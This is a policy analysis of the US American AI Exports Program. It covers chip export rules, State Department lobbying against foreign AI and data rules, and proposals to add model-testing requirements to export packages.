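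The Chinese proposal exempts already-public technology and access through apps and online services. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Chinese policy seems to be moving towards free release of basic models, security reviews for advanced ones and a ban on exporting the most sensitive. A country could keep using a Chinese model it had already downloaded, but might not get the next version.

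An American diplomat can therefore say truthfully that relying on China is risky too. But this is a better argument for using several suppliers than for buying American. The diplomat still can't promise uninterrupted access, because Commerce decides when to impose controls. Kerry wants Congress to create a regular system for reviewing advanced models, and wants the administration to involve allies in safety reviews. Diplomats could then at least explain to buyers what might trigger a restriction.

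### Promoting chips while restricting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its new chip rule on 16 November, the day Commerce named the first consortia, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule introduced the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The rule also limits remote access. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use.

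The rule addresses a real problem. The America First Policy Institute describes a data centre in Malaysia where ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. This was legal, but it gave ByteDance the use of chips that the United States would not let it import. If the program helped finance a similar data centre, it could strengthen the Chinese companies it is meant to counter.

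However, the rule makes the program's work harder in some of the countries where that work could matter most. IFP recommends Brazil and Indonesia as priority markets because American and Chinese companies are competing there. It also recommends extra security measures in Indonesia and Malaysia, but advises the government to align export promotion and export controls from the start so that a new restriction does not delay a sale.

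A U.S. diplomat in Jakarta now has to offer Indonesia American AI while explaining why the United States considers the country a diversion risk. The exemption for American owners also weakens the claim that American packages provide sovereignty. Before discussing delivery dates, the diplomat needs to know who will own the data centre and who will rent its capacity. The embassy might also have to warn the Indonesian government about penalties, since Commerce is considering import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

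The Qatar agreement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced on 23 November, offers a more attractive arrangement. Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. In return, the agreement imposes rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks. The 300,000 total is a ceiling on exports, not an order, but it exceeds the lowest estimate of China's entire output in 2025.

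Diplomats can cite Qatar as evidence that a country may own advanced American chips if it accepts strict security conditions. The arrangement will be hard to repeat widely, though. IFP notes that the 2025 agreements with the United Arab Emirates took a year of intensive, high-level work, and that American officials cannot do the same in dozens of countries at once. It also considers the Gulf a poor use of the program's limited resources, because American companies are already expanding there. Indonesia's government could reasonably ask for the same terms as Qatar, and the American ambassador would have to refer the request to Commerce.

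## What does State's sales role mean for AI safety norms?

State's sales role gives American diplomats a commercial reason to oppose strict AI rules abroad, although they already opposed some before the American AI Exports Program existed. The program requires companies to guard their technology against theft and hacking, but not to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. It could therefore spread good security practices while doing little for safety norms on how AI systems are tested and limited.

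### What a package must protect against

"AI safety" can refer to several kinds of protection, and the program treats them differently. The table shows how the program's requirements would apply to the hypothetical consortium selling hospital software in Indonesia.

| Concern | What could go wrong | What the consortium must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and diversion | A local partner resells the chips to a Chinese company, or a spy copies the model | A description of its export-control compliance, including sensitive items, destinations and uses |
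| Cybersecurity | A hacker steals patient records | A description of its privacy and security measures and the standards they meet |
| Dangerous behaviour and misuse | The model recommends a fatal dose, or helps someone make a pathogen | No test results |

In its call for proposals, the International Trade Administration asks that the measures in a package's security layer meet American cybersecurity standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework, or comparable standards that suit the target market.

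Neither the required contents of a proposal nor the selection criteria mention testing a model for dangerous abilities or misuse, so a consortium could submit a complete application without having done any such testing. Commerce could still ask about it, because the criteria allow for "other risk-mitigation considerations" under national security.

A secure data centre can still run a model that behaves badly. The Indonesian data centre could keep every hacker out while its model gives doctors bad advice. The program leaves testing for such problems to the companies and the buyer's government. Many developers do test their models, and Indonesian law might require the hospital software to pass a medical review.

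### How selling AI can change foreign rules

A product can influence the rules that govern it. If Indonesia's hospitals ran software built to NIST's standards, Indonesian regulators would have a practical reason to adopt those standards. William Kimmitt, Commerce's under secretary for international trade, has said the program should help ensure that the world builds AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration. IFP suggests measuring the program's success partly by how many foreign organisations adopt American or international security standards, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This influence could make AI safer in countries with few rules of their own.

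State can also influence foreign rules directly, through its duties to support "pro-innovation" regulation and to analyse rules that impede American products. Suppose Indonesia proposed a law requiring an independent laboratory to test medical AI, and the consortium complained that this would delay its contract by six months. The embassy would have to decide whether the law was a reasonable precaution or a trade barrier, but the order does not direct State to weigh the harm a rule might prevent.

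State's recent lobbying on technology rules shows how it might use this influence. On 18 February 2026 Rubio signed a cable telling diplomats to oppose "unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates", according to *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (Reuters via CP24, 2026). The cable's stated reasons were that such laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and can enable censorship. Diplomats were also to track proposals that would restrict cross-border data flows, and to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Japan and other countries set up in 2022 to support both data flows and privacy.

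The cable criticised data localisation and the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. In 2025 Rubio had also ordered diplomats to build opposition to the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large social media companies remove illegal content.

These campaigns show that State is willing to lobby against foreign technology rules it considers harmful to American companies or free speech. They are weak evidence about its attitude to AI safety law because they concern data and online content rather than the testing of AI models.

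The cable also fits awkwardly with the program's sales pitch. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi that month, Kratsios (2026) told governments that American technology could help them keep sensitive data within their borders. The two positions are compatible, since a company can offer local storage without a law requiring it, but a health minister might understandably see a mixed message when one American official offers local storage and another objects to making it compulsory.

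### Lobbying on AI safety law

The evidence from Brussels is more direct. In spring 2025 the US Mission to the EU, State's embassy to the bloc, wrote to the European Commission opposing a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that the code set stricter standards for developers of advanced AI on transparency, risk reduction and copyright. It was voluntary but meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, under which developers of advanced models can face fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

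The letter, which also went to several European governments, argued against adopting the code in its current form. A person familiar with it told Volpicelli and colleagues that it called the code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole. The letter is not public, so it is unclear how much of the objection was to the safety provisions and how much to the copyright ones.

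It is also unclear whether the letter had any effect. The Commission said it would not back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The final code was due in May 2025 but came out in July, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) noted, shortly before the AI Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August.

American companies were lobbying at the same time. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable and infeasible", and a Google executive said the code's guidelines on third-party testing went too far. Kroet (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that technology companies had "weakened the rules around advanced AI".

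Some of the weakening seems to have come before the letter. In March, EU lawmakers complained that the third draft presented certain mandatory duties, including testing models for discrimination and disinformation, as "entirely voluntary". Fortune (2025) reported that they worried the Commission was trying to please the Trump administration. If they were right, American pressure might have worked before State put anything in writing.

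The letter came about three months before Trump created the program, so State's sales role cannot explain it. The administration already regarded European AI rules as a burden on American companies. The program gives diplomats another reason to oppose such rules and will probably bring them more complaints from companies, but ending the program would probably not change the policy.

In January 2026 Kratsios told a House subcommittee that the administration was pushing back against global AI governance at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere, and defending American companies from "stifling regulatory regimes" abroad (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). He described the exports program immediately afterward.

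In New Delhi, Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that focusing policy on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. Kratsios works for the White House, but the delegation included Helberg, State's senior economic official, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

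The United States did, however, sign the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7, after refusing to join the statement from the previous summit in Paris. The declaration calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for public trust, but its commitments are voluntary. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says the signature may be a sign that Washington will accept nonbinding cooperation. Kratsios also said in New Delhi that some regulation is necessary to earn public trust, and that he preferred rules for particular sectors and uses. By that standard, State could support an Indonesian law on medical AI while opposing a general law on advanced models.

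### Will American exports raise or lower standards?

Critics fear that a department responsible for sales will treat other countries' protections as obstacles. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud computing expert who once sat on the board that regulates the Dutch intelligence services, made this complaint about the February cable. He said the previous administration had tried to woo European customers, while this one was "demanding that Europeans disregard their own data privacy regulations", CP24 reported.

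Hubert was talking about privacy, but the letter about the EU code suggests that the concern applies to AI safety too. State's incentives add to the concern, because it reports its commercial work in dollars and would struggle to put a comparable figure on an accident that a foreign testing law had prevented. Its diplomats could also lose credibility. If an embassy had spent a year arguing against Indonesia's testing law, Indonesian officials might not listen when it later asked them to restrict a dangerous model.

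So far, State's sales role has been consistent with the administration's policy, so its separate effect is hard to isolate. A better test would come if a future president wanted stricter international rules and State had to choose between supporting them and protecting a large contract.

Supporters of the program reply that American AI is safer than the alternatives, so selling more of it raises standards. Kratsios said in New Delhi that industry benchmarks show American services offer "greater robustness and security", but he did not name the benchmarks. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) argues that the spread of Chinese AI would give Beijing new ways to spy on other countries and coerce them. That is a serious reason to prefer an American supplier, especially for government data, but it concerns only who controls the system. An American model could still make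 harmful errors, such as giving a doctor bad advice.

The claim that American models get more outside testing has some support. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models and published a report in autumn 2025 on the national security implications of DeepSeek. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the January hearing, called the report strong. However, CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the exports program, so a foreign buyer might reasonably want a second opinion on its comparisons with Chinese models. Obernolte wants Congress to establish CAISI in law so that each new administration does not have to build its own version.

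An American model can still be unsafe. At the same hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced thousands of sexual images of people without their consent, including images of children. She said the company responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. Kratsios answered that misuse of AI tools requires accountability, "not necessarily blanket restrictions", according to Lima-Strong. No public evidence links Grok to an export package, but the call for proposals would not require a similar product to pass a test for this kind of misuse.

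Under the program, buying an American package also doesn't guarantee a well-tested American model, because the model can be a foreign open-weight one. Kratsios promotes local fine-tuning, which is further training to suit a country's language or needs. This can make a model more useful but can also weaken safeguards that the original developer tested.

Both sides could be right, because one is mainly talking about products and the other about rules. For example, an Indonesian hospital might replace a poorly tested Chinese model with a better American one in the same year that Indonesia drops its plan for independent testing under American pressure. Patients would probably be safer at first, but they would depend on the supplier to test later versions without any law requiring it.

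### Joining sales to safeguards

Several think tanks want the program to ask more of companies. IFP's proposal comes closest to filling the gap in model testing. It wants packages to include a "sovereign evaluations toolkit", with which a buyer could test a model before relying on it:

1. CAISI would write a design for the toolkit, and the government would give priority to packages that included it.
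2. The buyer would receive software for running standard tests, along with hardware to run the model on. The tests would check whether the model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards.
3. The buyer would add its own tests, for example of whether the model follows Indonesian medical rules.
4. Confidential computing would let the buyer test a closed model on local machines without seeing its trained parameters, which the developer wants to protect.
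5. The buyer could check that the version it tested was the version it would use.

IFP presents this testing mainly as a way to win customers, since buyers could run the same tests on Chinese models to look for censorship or hidden weaknesses. That makes it attractive to State, whose diplomats could invite a ministry to check American claims for itself. It would also suit an administration that opposes global rules, because each country would decide what to test.

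Many ministries lack the staff to interpret the toolkit's results, and a small buyer might have no way to make the developer fix a problem. The tests could also miss dangers. Brookings reports that experts in New Delhi discussed how new models outgrow existing tests, although checking the reliability of known abilities is easier.

Other proposals focus on security. CNAS wants the program to require national security safeguards that vary with a company's role in the package. A cloud company that controls thousands of advanced chips would presumably have to do more than one that makes an appointment-booking app. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) recommends that NIST set and regularly review mandatory cyber and physical security standards for data centres, contractors and communications systems.

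FDD would also set a lower threshold for foreign ownership. The call for proposals bars a security or application supplier if a country of concern, or a company or citizen from one, holds a majority stake. FDD would require disclosure when a foreign adversary's stake reached 10%, or 5% in sensitive sectors such as healthcare, and might exclude the company. A software maker with a 30% Chinese shareholder could therefore join the hospital consortium under the current ownership rule, but FDD's rule might keep it out.

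IFP proposes its own security conditions for packages that give foreign countries large amounts of computing power. Companies would have to keep records of where the hardware is, report changes of ownership and accept government audits. They would also have to certify that nobody would use the equipment for surveillance or military purposes contrary to American security interests. This last condition addresses misuse by the customer, which testing the model alone could not prevent. IFP would keep restrictions on small exports light to avoid slowing ordinary sales.

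### The bill in Congress

Some of these ideas appear in H.R. 6996, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, which Representative Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, introduced on 9 January 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 37 to 7 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). As of June, that was the bill's latest recorded action, according to WTFVote's *Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (2026).

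Fine also offered the text that month as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House appears not to have taken it up, because the Fine amendment in the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, concerns foreign gifts to military colleges.

The bill would require State to produce a diplomatic strategy within 180 days of enactment for opening foreign markets and explaining the benefits of American AI. Trump's order sets no such deadline. The strategy would also cover how to use America's position in international bodies to advance approaches to AI governance that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". State could promote American safety standards under that wording, but it would not have to.

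In other respects the bill has moved work away from State. The original version put the Secretary of State in charge of removing foreign barriers, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6996* (2026). Fine's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, gives that job to Commerce, which would consult State.

Commerce would also work with State, Defense, Energy and foreign buyers on measures to keep adversaries from accessing American AI, including remotely. A separate "confidence initiative" would develop practices, products or standards to reassure large national buyers about privacy, confidentiality, security and effectiveness. IFP's toolkit could fit within this initiative, but the bill requires no tests for dangerous behaviour.

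Fine's bill uses the word "safety" only once, where it requires a study comparing American AI with foreign alternatives on several measures, including "risk and safety". Commerce would have 360 days to report the results to Congress. It would also have to publish estimates of the program's success every six months for five years. These would cover chips, data centres, model use and cloud revenue, but not accidents, misuse or test results.
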